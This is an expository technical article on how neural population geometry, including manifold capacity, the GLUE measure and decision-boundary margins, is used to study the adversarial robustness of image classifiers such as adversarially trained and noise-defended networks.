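# Neural population geometry and adversarial robustness: measuring how a classifier's class manifolds and decision boundary change

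## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the two spaces in which geometry is measured

Neural population geometry is the study of the shapes formed by the joint activity of many biological or artificial neurons across many stimuli. A layer of 640 units responds to an image with 640 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 640-dimensional space. Its responses to a thousand pictures of cats form a cloud of a thousand points. Researchers measure how large this cloud is, how many directions it extends in, and how easily a flat surface can separate it from the cloud for dogs.

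Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause an error. Ordinary image classifiers have almost none. Researchers have found ways to train or build more robust networks, and geometric methods can be used to find out what has changed inside them.

The approach comes from the neuroscience of vision. In 2007 James DiCarlo and David Cox described object recognition as "untangling". In the retina, the responses to one object in all its positions, sizes and lightings form a curved sheet that winds around the sheets of other objects. Successive brain areas flatten and separate the sheets until a weighted sum of neural responses can tell the objects apart. In a 2021 review, SueYeon Chung and Larry Abbott described the field under its present name, neural population geometry. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role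 of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) applied the methods to networks under adversarial attack. DiCarlo, Cox and Chung were among the co-authors.

### One boundary, flat in one space and bent in the other

Almost every modern classifier has two parts. The first, written h, turns an input x into the activity h(x) of the last hidden layer (the "last layer" from here on). The second is a linear readout, which turns that activity into one score per class:

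f(x) = W h(x) + b

The matrix W has one row wᵢ for each class i, so the score of class i is fᵢ(x) = wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ, where h is the only nonlinear part. The network picks the class with the highest score.

Geometry can be measured in two spaces, input space and feature space. Input space has one axis for each number in the input. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so their input space has 3,072 axes. Feature space has one axis for each unit of the last hidden layer. WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network common in this literature, has 640 such units.

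A class manifold is the cloud of points that many inputs of one class produce in feature space. "Manifold" normally implies a smooth surface, but the methods require only the points. Dapello and colleagues also use exemplar manifolds, the clouds produced by many perturbed or noisy versions of a single input. Some papers instead define class manifolds in input space. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018), for example, uses the term for the set of possible images of a class.

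The decision boundary between classes i and j is where their scores are equal. With the score gap written as

Fᵢⱼ(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h(x) + (bᵢ − bⱼ),

the boundary is the set where Fᵢⱼ = 0. In feature space this is a linear equation in the activity z = h(x), so the boundary is a flat hyperplane at right angles to the vector wᵢ − wⱼ. (Only the part of it where i and j outscore every other class affects the network's answer.) In input space the same equation runs through h, and its solutions form a surface that usually bends.

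*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) studies a common type of network that combines linear operations with piecewise linear ones, such as the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Such a network divides input space into a vast number of flat-sided cells, and within each cell the whole classifier is a linear map plus a constant. The decision boundary is therefore flat within each cell and can bend only where it crosses into another.

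### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

An adversarial perturbation of an input x with correct class c is a vector δ, of size at most ε, such that the classifier assigns x + δ to a class other than c. The size of δ is usually measured by its L2 norm or its L∞ norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value.

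With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values move that far, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

Increasing robustness in one norm can reduce it in the other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two classes that lie on concentric spheres. The boundary that is safest against L2 changes is a third sphere halfway between them. The boundary that is safest against L∞ changes comes much closer to the inner sphere at some points, where the L2 distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√d in d dimensions. For radii of 1 and 3 in 500 dimensions, the L2-optimal boundary is at a distance of 1 from the inner sphere, while the L∞-optimal boundary comes within about 0.12 of it. A claim that a network is robust therefore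 means little without the norm and the perturbation budget.

Their paper also gives a geometric reason why adversarial perturbations are so easy to find. If the natural images of a class vary in far fewer directions than input space has dimensions, a classifier can classify every natural image correctly and still misclassify points just off the set of natural images in many directions. To be robust, it must be correct everywhere within distance ε of that set, a region that has the full dimension of input space.

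The standard way to search for a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one step of the L∞ version as

δ ← proj( δ + α · sign(∇L) )

Here L is the loss, which training minimizes, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. The search starts from a random δ within the budget. Each step moves every input value by α in whichever direction raises the loss, despite the word "descent" in the method's name, and "proj" then cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. The single-step version is the fast gradient sign method.

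Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial perturbation within the budget. Nobody can search the whole ε-ball around an image, so in practice an input counts as robust when a set of strong attacks fails on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. The usual set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks, including refined versions of PGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, lists a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training at 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% robust accuracy for a budget of 8/255.

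### Interventions that make networks more robust

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label and the maximum runs over δ. PGD solves the inner problem approximately, commonly with ten steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of such a training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one. The PGD version goes back to Madry and colleagues in 2017, whose network stands at 44.04% on RobustBench.

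TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, splits the error under attack into mistakes on clean inputs and correct answers that flip because the decision boundary is too close to the input. Its loss has a term for each. The first is the usual loss on the clean input. The second, as given in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), is β times the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the network's class probabilities for x and for a perturbed x. This second term doesn't use the correct label. It penalizes changes in the network's output near x, which pushes the boundary away from the data.

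The weight β controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but raising it doesn't always improve robust accuracy. In a sweep by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raising β from 2 to 6 steadily lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%.

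A different intervention needs no adversarial examples in training. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNets, which replace the first layers of a convolutional network with a model of the primate primary visual cortex. The model consists of filters that respond to oriented edges, a fixed nonlinearity, and random noise fitted to recordings from primate neurons. The noise stays on during training and use, so the same image produces a slightly different response each time. Dapello and colleagues found that a version with simpler Gaussian noise performs similarly. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) later reports, from experiments with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, that clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level. Noise with a full covariance matrix, which lets units vary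 together, significantly improved accuracy under attack.

Finally, regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to favour a chosen geometry directly. The penalty can apply to the curvature of the loss or to the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the network's outputs change with its inputs. GrokAlign, from Walker and colleagues, encourages every row of the Jacobian to align with the training input. They prove that this alignment gives the greatest local robustness among linear models that meet a constraint on their constant terms. Curvature and Jacobian penalties have a mixed record under strong attack. On RobustBench, a curvature-regularised network reaches 38.50% robust accuracy, and one with an adversarially regularised Jacobian reaches 0.26%.

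### The best robust accuracy so far

As of December 2026, the highest robust accuracy for a deterministic classifier on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm is 74.97%, with 95.76% accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues reached it by training a large vision transformer with TRADES on a mixture of real images and synthetic ones from a diffusion model. That network is not listed on RobustBench, where the top entry is a WideResNet from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy after training on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the WideResNet first in June 2026.

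Two higher accuracies have been reported, but a second attack lowered each. The same WideResNet with an added operator, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operator. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% for a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. Because the oscillators start from random states, the evaluation used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. When the same group computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred them to the oscillator network, accuracy fell to 70.59%. This lower figure is the better upper bound on robust accuracy, since any successful attack counts. Randomised networks are hard to attack properly, which is why the leaderboard excludes them, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion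 Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026).

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarially trained networks of many sizes and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90% rather than reach 100%. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that people's accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label.

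### Distance to the boundary in the two spaces

An attack succeeds when it moves an input across the decision boundary, so the natural geometric quantity to measure is the margin, the distance from the input to the boundary. The margin has a simple formula in each space.

Start in feature space, at the point h(x) for an input that the network puts in class i, with j as the rival class. Move a distance t straight against the vector wᵢ − wⱼ. The score gap falls by t‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm, and no other direction lowers it faster. The gap therefore reaches zero at

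distance in feature space = |Fᵢⱼ(x)| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

This is exact, because the boundary there is flat.

In input space, replace the gap by its linear approximation around x:

Fᵢⱼ(x + δ) ≈ Fᵢⱼ(x) + ∇Fᵢⱼ(x) · δ

The shortest δ that brings the right-hand side to zero points straight down the gradient, which gives

distance in input space ≈ |Fᵢⱼ(x)| / ‖∇Fᵢⱼ(x)‖

The chain rule ties the two formulas together. If J(x) is the Jacobian of h, with one row per feature and one column per input value, then

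∇Fᵢⱼ(x) = J(x)ᵀ (wᵢ − wⱼ)

The numerators are the same, but the denominators differ by how h transforms small changes of the input. With several rival classes, the smallest distance counts. Walker and colleagues define this distance as local robustness, the L2 length of the smallest change to the input that alters the class in the linear approximation around x. The approximation is exact for a piecewise linear network if the change stays inside one cell, but it can be very inaccurate over longer distances.

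An invented example shows how much the two margins can differ. Suppose a standard network and a more robust one classify the same image, using the same readout weights for the two classes being compared.

| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 4 | 1.5 |
| Norm of wᵢ − wⱼ | 2 | 2 |
| Norm of the gradient ∇Fᵢⱼ | 20 | 1 |
| Distance in feature space | 2 | 0.75 |
| Distance in input space (first order) | 0.2 | 1.5 |

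The robust network has less than half the standard network's margin in feature space but more than seven times its margin in input space. The order reverses because the networks differ in their stretch factor ‖∇Fᵢⱼ‖ / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, the rate at which a small, well-aimed change of the input moves the features towards the boundary. The feature margin is the input margin multiplied by this factor, which is 10 in the standard network and 0.5 in the robust one. Judging by the last layer alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that this image is easier to attack in the robust network.

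For an L∞ attack, the same derivation holds except that the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The best step moves every input value equally far, which is why PGD uses the sign of the gradient. The sum depends on how the gradient is spread over the pixels. If the robust network's gradient has 3,072 entries of equal size, its input distance of 1.5 in L2 becomes about 6.9/255 in L∞, just inside the standard budget of 8/255. An L2 attack of size 0.5 would then fail on this image, but the usual L∞ attack would succeed.

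A feature-space margin guarantees a minimum input margin if changing the input never moves the features by more than K times the size of the change. The input margin is then at least the feature margin divided by K. A small feature margin does not imply a small input margin, because the nearest boundary point in feature space may be one that an attacker cannot reach, since h maps no input to it. For example, the point may require negative activity from units whose output is never negative.

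The raw feature distance also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the readout weights by ten makes distances in feature space ten times larger, but it leaves the scores for every input unchanged, and so the input margins too. Comparisons between networks in feature space therefore need quantities that do not depend on overall scale, such as the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre, or manifold capacity, which is the number of classes per feature dimension that hyperplanes can separate.

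## Manifold capacity: measuring how separable the classes are in the last layer

A linear classifier can separate only a limited number of randomly labelled points. Suppose P points are placed at random in N dimensions and each is given a random label, +1 or −1. A weight vector w separates them if w · x is positive for every point labelled +1 and negative for every point labelled −1, so that the two groups lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane w · x = 0. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of the possible labellings can be separated this way. The fraction is exactly half at P = 2N, and in high dimensions it falls abruptly around that point. With 640 dimensions, as in the last layer of WideResNet-28-10, about 99% of the labellings of 1,200 points are separable, but only about 1.5% of the labellings of 1,360. The capacity for random points is therefore 2 points per dimension, or half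 a dimension per point.

Manifold capacity extends this count from points to class manifolds. All points in a class now share a label, and the hyperplane must have them all on the same side. Any weighted average of the points then lies on that side too, so the theory treats each class as its convex hull, the set of all such averages. Capacity, written α, is the largest number of classes per dimension at which most labellings remain separable.

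Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018), who developed the theory in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, bound the capacity α by two extreme cases. If every cloud shrinks to a point, each class uses up half a dimension and α is 2. If every cloud extends without limit in K directions, the hyperplane must run parallel to all of them. This uses up K dimensions per class, plus half a dimension for the cloud's position, so α is 1/(K + ½), or about 0.095 for K = 10. Finite sampling also sets a lower bound. If the M sampled points of a class are unrelated to one another, each uses up half a dimension and α is 2/M, which is 0.04 for 50 points.

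### The mean-field theory and its anchor points

Between these extremes, capacity depends on the shape of the clouds. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky calculate it with the mean-field approximation, a technique from statistical physics that replaces the combined effect of all the other classes on one class with a random vector.

We describe a class by its centre and the K directions in which its points vary, using units that put the centre at distance 1 from the origin. Each point then has coordinates (1, s), where s is its offset from the centre. A weight vector acts on the class through K + 1 numbers, V = (v₀, v), and puts all its points on the positive side if v₀ + v · s ≥ 0 for every s.

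Now draw T = (t₀, t), which consists of K + 1 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. T stands for the weights that the other classes, with their random positions and labels, would impose. If T already has the cloud on the positive side, the class costs nothing in this draw. If not, find the nearest V that does. The squared length of this correction, averaged over many draws, is the number of dimensions that the class uses up:

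1/α = average over T of min ‖V − T‖², with v₀ + v · s ≥ 0 for every s

For a single point at s = 0, the condition is v₀ ≥ 0. Half of the draws violate it, and the average squared correction over all draws is ½, so α is 2, as expected.

After a correction the hyperplane just touches the cloud, at one point, along an edge or face, or across the whole cloud. The anchor point s̃ is the point of contact, or a weighted average if there are several. It gives the cost of a draw in closed form, [−t₀ − t · s̃]₊² / (1 + ‖s̃‖²), where [ ]₊ sets negative values to zero. Each draw has its own anchor point, and together they form a new cloud in which the parts of the class that restrict a separating hyperplane carry the most weight. Two statistics summarise this cloud:

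R = √⟨‖s̃‖²⟩ and D = ⟨(t · s̃ / ‖s̃‖)²⟩

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over draws. The effective radius R is the typical offset of the anchor points from the class centre, as a multiple of the centre's distance from the origin. The effective dimension D reflects how freely the anchor point can follow t. On a sphere in K dimensions the anchor point lies directly opposite t, so D is the average of ‖t‖², which is K. On a thin needle it can only jump between the two ends, and D is close to 1 even if the needle has a slight thickness in many other directions.

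For spheres, the theory gives the capacity explicitly:

α = (1 + R²) · α_point(R√D)

Here α_point(κ) is the capacity for single points that the classifier must separate with a margin of κ. It falls from 2 at κ = 0 to 0.52 at κ = 1, 0.20 at κ = 2 and 0.10 at κ = 3. The product R√D is the manifold width. When R is well below 1, the factor in front has little effect, and classes of equal width have nearly equal capacity. Capacity can therefore be low even when R is small. With R = 0.2, it is about 1.5 if the classes vary in one direction and about 0.2 if they vary in 100.

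The theory assumes that the labels are random and that the centres and axes of different classes point in unrelated directions. For example, one labelling might put cats, trucks and frogs on one side and the other seven CIFAR-10 classes on the other. Although nobody trains a network for that task, the theory uses random labels because the number of objects for which a linear classifier can solve such tasks is a simple measure of how well separated the objects are, as Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) explain in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*.

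The assumption of unrelated directions is harder to defend, since the centres for cats and dogs usually lie closer together than those for cats and trucks. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to image classifiers in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. They removed the directions that the class centres shared, computed the capacity in the remaining space, and reported the correlation between centres separately. This correlation is usually measured as the average absolute cosine between pairs of centres. Cohen and colleagues found that capacity rises from the early layers to the late ones, while radius, dimension and centre correlation fall.

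### GLUE and the critical dimension

Such preprocessing doesn't work for all data. In *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that earlier capacity formulas often disagreed with simulations on brain recordings from mice, monkeys and humans. Their replacement, GLUE, named after the title's first words, drops both assumptions. It uses the measured clouds in their actual positions and whichever labellings the analyst chooses.

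GLUE starts from a simulated experiment. Project all the clouds onto a random subspace of n dimensions and check whether a hyperplane still separates them under a labelling y. Repeat this with many random subspaces, and let p(n) be the share of cases in which the clouds stay separable. The critical dimension N_crit is the smallest n for which p(n) is at least one half. Capacity is the number of classes divided by this dimension:

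α = P / N_crit

The projection is needed because a separability test in the full feature space would provide almost no information. In N dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can separate up to N points in general position under any labelling. Fifty images from each of two classes make only 100 points, so in a layer of 640 units they are separable even if the network has learned nothing. Reducing the number of dimensions until separation fails gives a graded measure of how separable the classes are.

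Simulating many projections is slow, so Chou, Kim and colleagues derived a formula:

N_crit ≈ average over t and y of min ‖v − t‖², with y_μ (v · x) ≥ 0 for every point x of every class μ

The vector t now has N independent standard normal entries, one per unit, and y_μ is the label of class μ. The minimisation is the same as in the mean-field theory, except that it covers all the classes at once.

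The weight vectors that separate the clouds form a cone, because multiplying a separating vector by any positive number gives another separating vector. Restricting a classifier to a random n-dimensional projection of the clouds is equivalent to restricting its weight vector to a random n-dimensional subspace. The clouds stay separable if that subspace meets the cone somewhere other than the origin. By a theorem in convex geometry, this almost always happens when n is clearly larger than the average squared distance from a Gaussian vector to the cone, and almost never when n is clearly smaller. This is why the average squared distance gives the critical dimension.

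### How to estimate it

The calculation needs only recorded activity and a standard solver for quadratic programs, which are problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

1. Record the last-layer activity for M inputs from each of P classes.
2. Draw a Gaussian vector t, and draw a labelling y from the chosen set.
3. Solve the quadratic program for the v nearest to t that satisfies all P × M inequalities. The solver also returns a weight λ ≥ 0 for each point, which can be positive only where the hyperplane touches that point.
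4. For each class, record the anchor point, which is the average of the class's points weighted by λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Chou, Kim and colleagues use 200 draws. The average of ‖v − t‖² is N_crit.
6. Average the anchor points of each class over all draws to get its anchor centre s₀. What is left of each anchor point after subtracting s₀ is its axis part s₁.

Measured capacity depends on the analyst's choices. Chou, Kim and colleagues label one class against all the rest, which is closer to an ordinary classification task than random labels are. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, analyse classes in pairs, with 50 points per class, and first transform the data to ensure that the clouds are separable. Capacities from the two schemes are not comparable.

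The choice of images also affects the measurement. For an analysis of ImageNet classifiers, Chou, Kim and colleagues drew 30 images per class from the 10% that the network classified most accurately. These images probably form a tighter cloud than the class as a whole. When two networks or recordings differ in size, the researchers recommend sampling the same number of units from both, and choosing the numbers of units and points from a range where changing them has little effect on the results.

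### What goes into the critical dimension

GLUE splits the critical dimension into contributions from three properties of the anchor points:

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ (1 + R⁻²)), or equivalently α = Ψ (1 + R⁻²) / D

D and R are again an effective dimension and radius, and Ψ is a new quantity, the effective utility. Their definitions use three averages over the draws. The first, a, is the average squared length of t after projection onto the space that the anchor points span. It equals N_crit. The second, b, is the same average for the axis parts alone. The third, c, also counts only the overlap of t with the axis parts, but it divides by the size of the whole anchor point. For a single class, the quantities to average are

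- a: (s · t)² / ‖s‖², where s = s₀ + s₁
- b: (s₁ · t)² / ‖s₁‖²
- c: (s₁ · t)² / (‖s₀‖² + ‖s₁‖²)

and the three measures are

D = b / P, R = √(c / (b − c)), Ψ = c / a

Substituting the definitions of D, R and Ψ into the formula for α gives P/a, whatever the data, so the split into these three quantities is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. The capacity formula itself can be tested against simulated projections, and Chou, Kim and colleagues report a close match on all seven of their neural datasets. In recordings from mice learning to classify sounds, the predicted and simulated numbers of neurons needed to separate the two classes had a correlation of 0.99.

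The effective dimension D is the average number of directions in which a class varies. A higher D makes separation harder. D also depends on how the classes lie relative to each other. If they vary along the same directions, one hyperplane can run parallel to the variation of all of them, and D falls. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues list values of D between about 6.5 and 13 for ImageNet networks.

The effective radius R compares the spread of a class with the distance of its centre from the origin. Like D, it depends on both the individual classes and how they are arranged. Chou, Kim and colleagues kept the true radius of artificial clouds fixed and made their centres more similar to each other, which raised R and lowered capacity. If R is larger in one network than in another, its classes may therefore be more spread out, or their centres may be closer together. The centre correlation helps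 to distinguish these two cases. Small samples can make the estimates of radius and dimension too low, because a few points cover a high-dimensional cloud poorly.

Utility Ψ is the fraction of the estimated capacity, (1 + R⁻²)/D, that the classes actually reach. The estimate alone was too high in all the datasets that Chou, Kim and colleagues tested. In the earlier formula for spheres, the capacity can't exceed 2, but the estimate grows without limit as R shrinks towards zero, so Ψ must go to zero. For spheres in ten dimensions, Ψ is about 0.91 at R = 1, 0.72 at R = 0.5 and 0.12 at R = 0.1. A low Ψ is therefore a sign that a network has compressed its classes further than separation requires. The ImageNet networks have values between 0.89 and 0.96.

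Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has 50 classes with D = 10 and Ψ = 0.9. At R = 0.5, the factor 1 + R⁻² is 5, so capacity is 0.9 × 5 / 10 = 0.45 and the critical dimension is 50 / 0.45, or about 111. At R = 1, the factor is 2, which lowers capacity to 0.18 and raises the critical dimension to about 278. The table adds two more cases. Its last column gives the number of classes of this kind that a layer of 640 units could hold, which is 640 times the capacity.

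| R | D | Ψ | Capacity α | N_crit for 50 classes | Classes that fit in 640 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 111 | 288 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 278 | 115 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 444 | 72 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 111 | 288 |

Doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 reduces capacity far more than doubling it again, because 1 + R⁻² can't fall below 1. In the first and last rows, compact classes with ten directions of variation are as separable as classes twice as wide with only four. So if two networks differ in capacity, we can't tell from capacity alone whether the radius or the dimension changed, and two networks with equal capacity can still have differently shaped classes.

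The example holds Ψ fixed for simplicity, but in real data the three factors tend to change together. For uncorrelated ten-dimensional spheres, reducing R from 1 to 0.5 also lowers Ψ, so capacity roughly doubles, from 0.18 to 0.36, instead of rising by the factor of 2.5 expected with Ψ fixed.

### Support vector machines, linear probes and the participation ratio

A support vector machine finds the hyperplane with the largest margin for one labelling in the full feature space. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of the support vectors, which are the points closest to the hyperplane. Similarly, GLUE's correction v − t is a weighted sum of the points that the hyperplane touches. But a support vector machine can choose the best direction in the full space, whereas GLUE averages over random directions. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues therefore describe the support vector machine as a best-case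 measure of separability and GLUE as an average-case measure. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) instead calls the support vector machine's margin a worst-case measure. Both descriptions fit, because the margin is the distance from the best hyperplane to the worst-placed point.

The two methods can give very different results. If two classes differ clearly in one of 640 features and vary widely in all the others, a support vector machine finds the useful feature and separates the classes with a good margin. A random projection mixes that feature with the rest, so it has to keep many dimensions before the classes become separable, which makes N_crit high. The network's own readout could use the feature just as the support vector machine does. A high N_crit therefore means that separation depends on a few particular directions, not that the network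 misclassifies its inputs.

A linear probe is a new linear classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen features and test on other inputs. Its accuracy shows whether a readout of those features works on unseen data. Capacity doesn't test this directly, because the calculation uses one set of points and holds none back. However, capacity can still distinguish between representations when probes give similar accuracies. In human brain scans, Chou, Kim and colleagues found that the capacity for telling body parts apart was highest in the area known to respond to bodies, and the capacity for telling types of face apart was highest in the area known to respond to faces. Decoding accuracy showed no consistent gain in either area.

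The participation ratio estimates dimension from the eigenvalues λᵢ of a class's covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio is 10 for ten equal eigenvalues and 3.6 for one eigenvalue of 9 and nine of 1. It is quick to calculate and needs no labels for other classes, but it counts all variation equally, including variation that doesn't affect separation from those classes. *Learning Efficient Coding of Natural Images with Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the mean-field radius and dimension of elliptical clouds also follow from eigenvalues. However, these eigenvalues come from the covariance matrix of the anchor points, not of the data.

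Over 22 recording sessions with one mouse that was learning to classify sounds, Chou, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 between the mouse's accuracy and GLUE's effective dimension. With the participation ratio, a simpler measure, the correlation was −0.16 and not statistically significant. This result comes from a single animal, and the participation ratio isn't always worse. In the image classifiers studied by Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, it was also among the strong predictors of how well features transfer to new classes.

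### Neither the trained readout nor input distance enters the measure

Capacity describes the features h(x) but not the weights W that the network has learned to apply to them. Replacing W with random numbers would reduce the network's accuracy to chance without changing N_crit. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) track N_crit to follow the quality of the features during training, and compare the accuracy of a linear probe with that of the network to find faults in the readout. In networks that fit their training data long before they generalise, they found that the features improved gradually throughout, while the readout remained biased towards the training examples. This omission of W matters for adversarial robustness because an attacker has to cross the boundary that the trained readout defines, and a hyperplane from a random projection or labelling may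 lie somewhere else.

Papers on capacity also use "robustness" in senses that don't involve a change to the input. Chou, Kim and colleagues equate higher capacity with greater "readout robustness", meaning that random linear readouts have a lower average error. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues call N_crit a measure of the robustness of linear separability because it shows how well separation survives random projection.

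The formula also doesn't include any distance in input space. It uses only the activity for a sample of inputs, not for the inputs between or around them. Two networks could produce identical activity for every image in the sample, and so have the same capacity, radius, dimension and utility, while features change gently around each image in one network and abruptly in the other. The second network would have a much larger stretch factor, and an attacker could fool it with much smaller perturbations. To account for perturbations, researchers have to include them in the clouds by recording the activity for attacked images or for many perturbed copies of a single image.

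## How attacks deform class and exemplar manifolds

In 2021 Dapello and colleagues made both kinds of recording in four image classifiers with different defences. All four were based on ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One had standard training, and one had adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The other two were VOneNets, which have a noisy, cortex-like first stage. One VOneNet had Poisson-like noise, which is stronger in more active units, and the other had Gaussian noise of the same strength in every unit.

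GLUE did not exist yet, so the group calculated capacity, radius and dimension with the mean-field theory. The calculated capacities closely matched simulated ones for both clean and attacked images in every layer they analysed, but were slightly too high where the classes were most separable.

### Two kinds of manifold for two questions

For the class manifolds, Dapello and colleagues took 50 images from each of 50 classes. They attacked each of the 2,500 images with 64 steps of PGD, using L∞ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, and recorded the activity for the clean and attacked versions. Even the larger budget is only a quarter of the one used in adversarial training.

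For the exemplar manifolds, the group took 100 images and made 50 perturbed versions of each, with budgets from 1/1020 to 8/255. They made each version with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, starting from a random point within the budget. PGD with 64 steps was unsuitable because it often reached the same perturbation from different starting points, especially in adversarially trained networks, so the versions would not have formed a cloud of distinct points. In both analyses, they randomly projected the activity onto 5,000 dimensions, which roughly preserves distances, and repeated the calculation with five random seeds.

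A class manifold shows whether a hyperplane can still separate the attacked images of a class from those of other classes, and the network's accuracy depends on something close to this. But it doesn't show how far each image has moved. If pictures of dogs already differ from one another in ten directions, an attack that moves each picture slightly along those directions may hardly change the class manifold, even though each picture's exemplar manifold has grown considerably.

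An exemplar manifold isolates this movement, because its points can differ only through the perturbation and the network's noise. However, its capacity measures how well hyperplanes can separate individual images, including images of the same class, which classification does not require. A network that responded identically to all images of dogs could not separate their exemplar manifolds, yet it might be very hard to attack.

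### Class manifolds under attack

In the last layer, the correlation between capacity and accuracy was 0.89 across the four networks, with no attack and with the two attack strengths. Capacities ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20, so each class used between 5 and about 12 dimensions.

The reported p-value for this correlation, 7.7 × 10⁻²³, overstates the evidence. A correlation of 0.89 needs 60 or more data points to give a p-value that small, but four networks in three conditions give only twelve combinations, and the five seeds repeat the analysis of the same networks and images. With twelve points, the p-value is about 0.0001, which is still strong evidence that capacity and accuracy vary together in these four networks.

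Attacks made the class manifolds wider and their centres more correlated, and both changes lower capacity. In Dapello and colleagues' plots, manifold widths range from roughly 3 to 5 and centre correlations from roughly 0.09 to 0.13. For spheres with a radius of 1, the mean-field formula gives capacities of about 0.20 at a width of 3 and 0.08 at a width of 5, which matches the measured range. As the attacks grew stronger, width increased fastest in the standard network, more slowly in the two noisy ones and most slowly in the adversarially trained one. Centre correlation also changed less in the more robust networks.

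Successful attacks should cause both changes. An untargeted attack pushes each image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Fifty pictures of dogs may end up among wolves, foxes, cats and sheep, which widens the dog manifold. If the same happens to every class, the class centres become more alike, because each is an average over a mixture of regions. A network in which fewer attacks succeed will therefore usually show less widening, whatever makes it robust. So measuring class manifolds confirms that the analysis detects the damage, but doesn't explain how the more robust networks avoid it.

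### Adversarial training keeps the cloud around an image small

Dapello and colleagues tracked the exemplar manifold around each image from the pixels to the last layer, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The manifold's width stayed roughly stable across layers in the adversarially trained network, but it expanded in the standard network and in the two networks defended with noise.

Width doesn't depend on the overall scale of the features, so a stable width means that the network doesn't amplify small changes much relative to the size of its responses. Width is related to the stretch factor, but it depends on all the sampled perturbations, whereas the stretch factor describes the direction that leads most quickly to the decision boundary.

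The perturbations in this comparison came from each network's own gradients, so the networks did not receive the same images. The adversarially trained network's clouds may have been smaller only because the attacks on it were more alike. To test this, the group repeated the analysis with random perturbations that moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget, using the same perturbed images for every network. The main differences remained.

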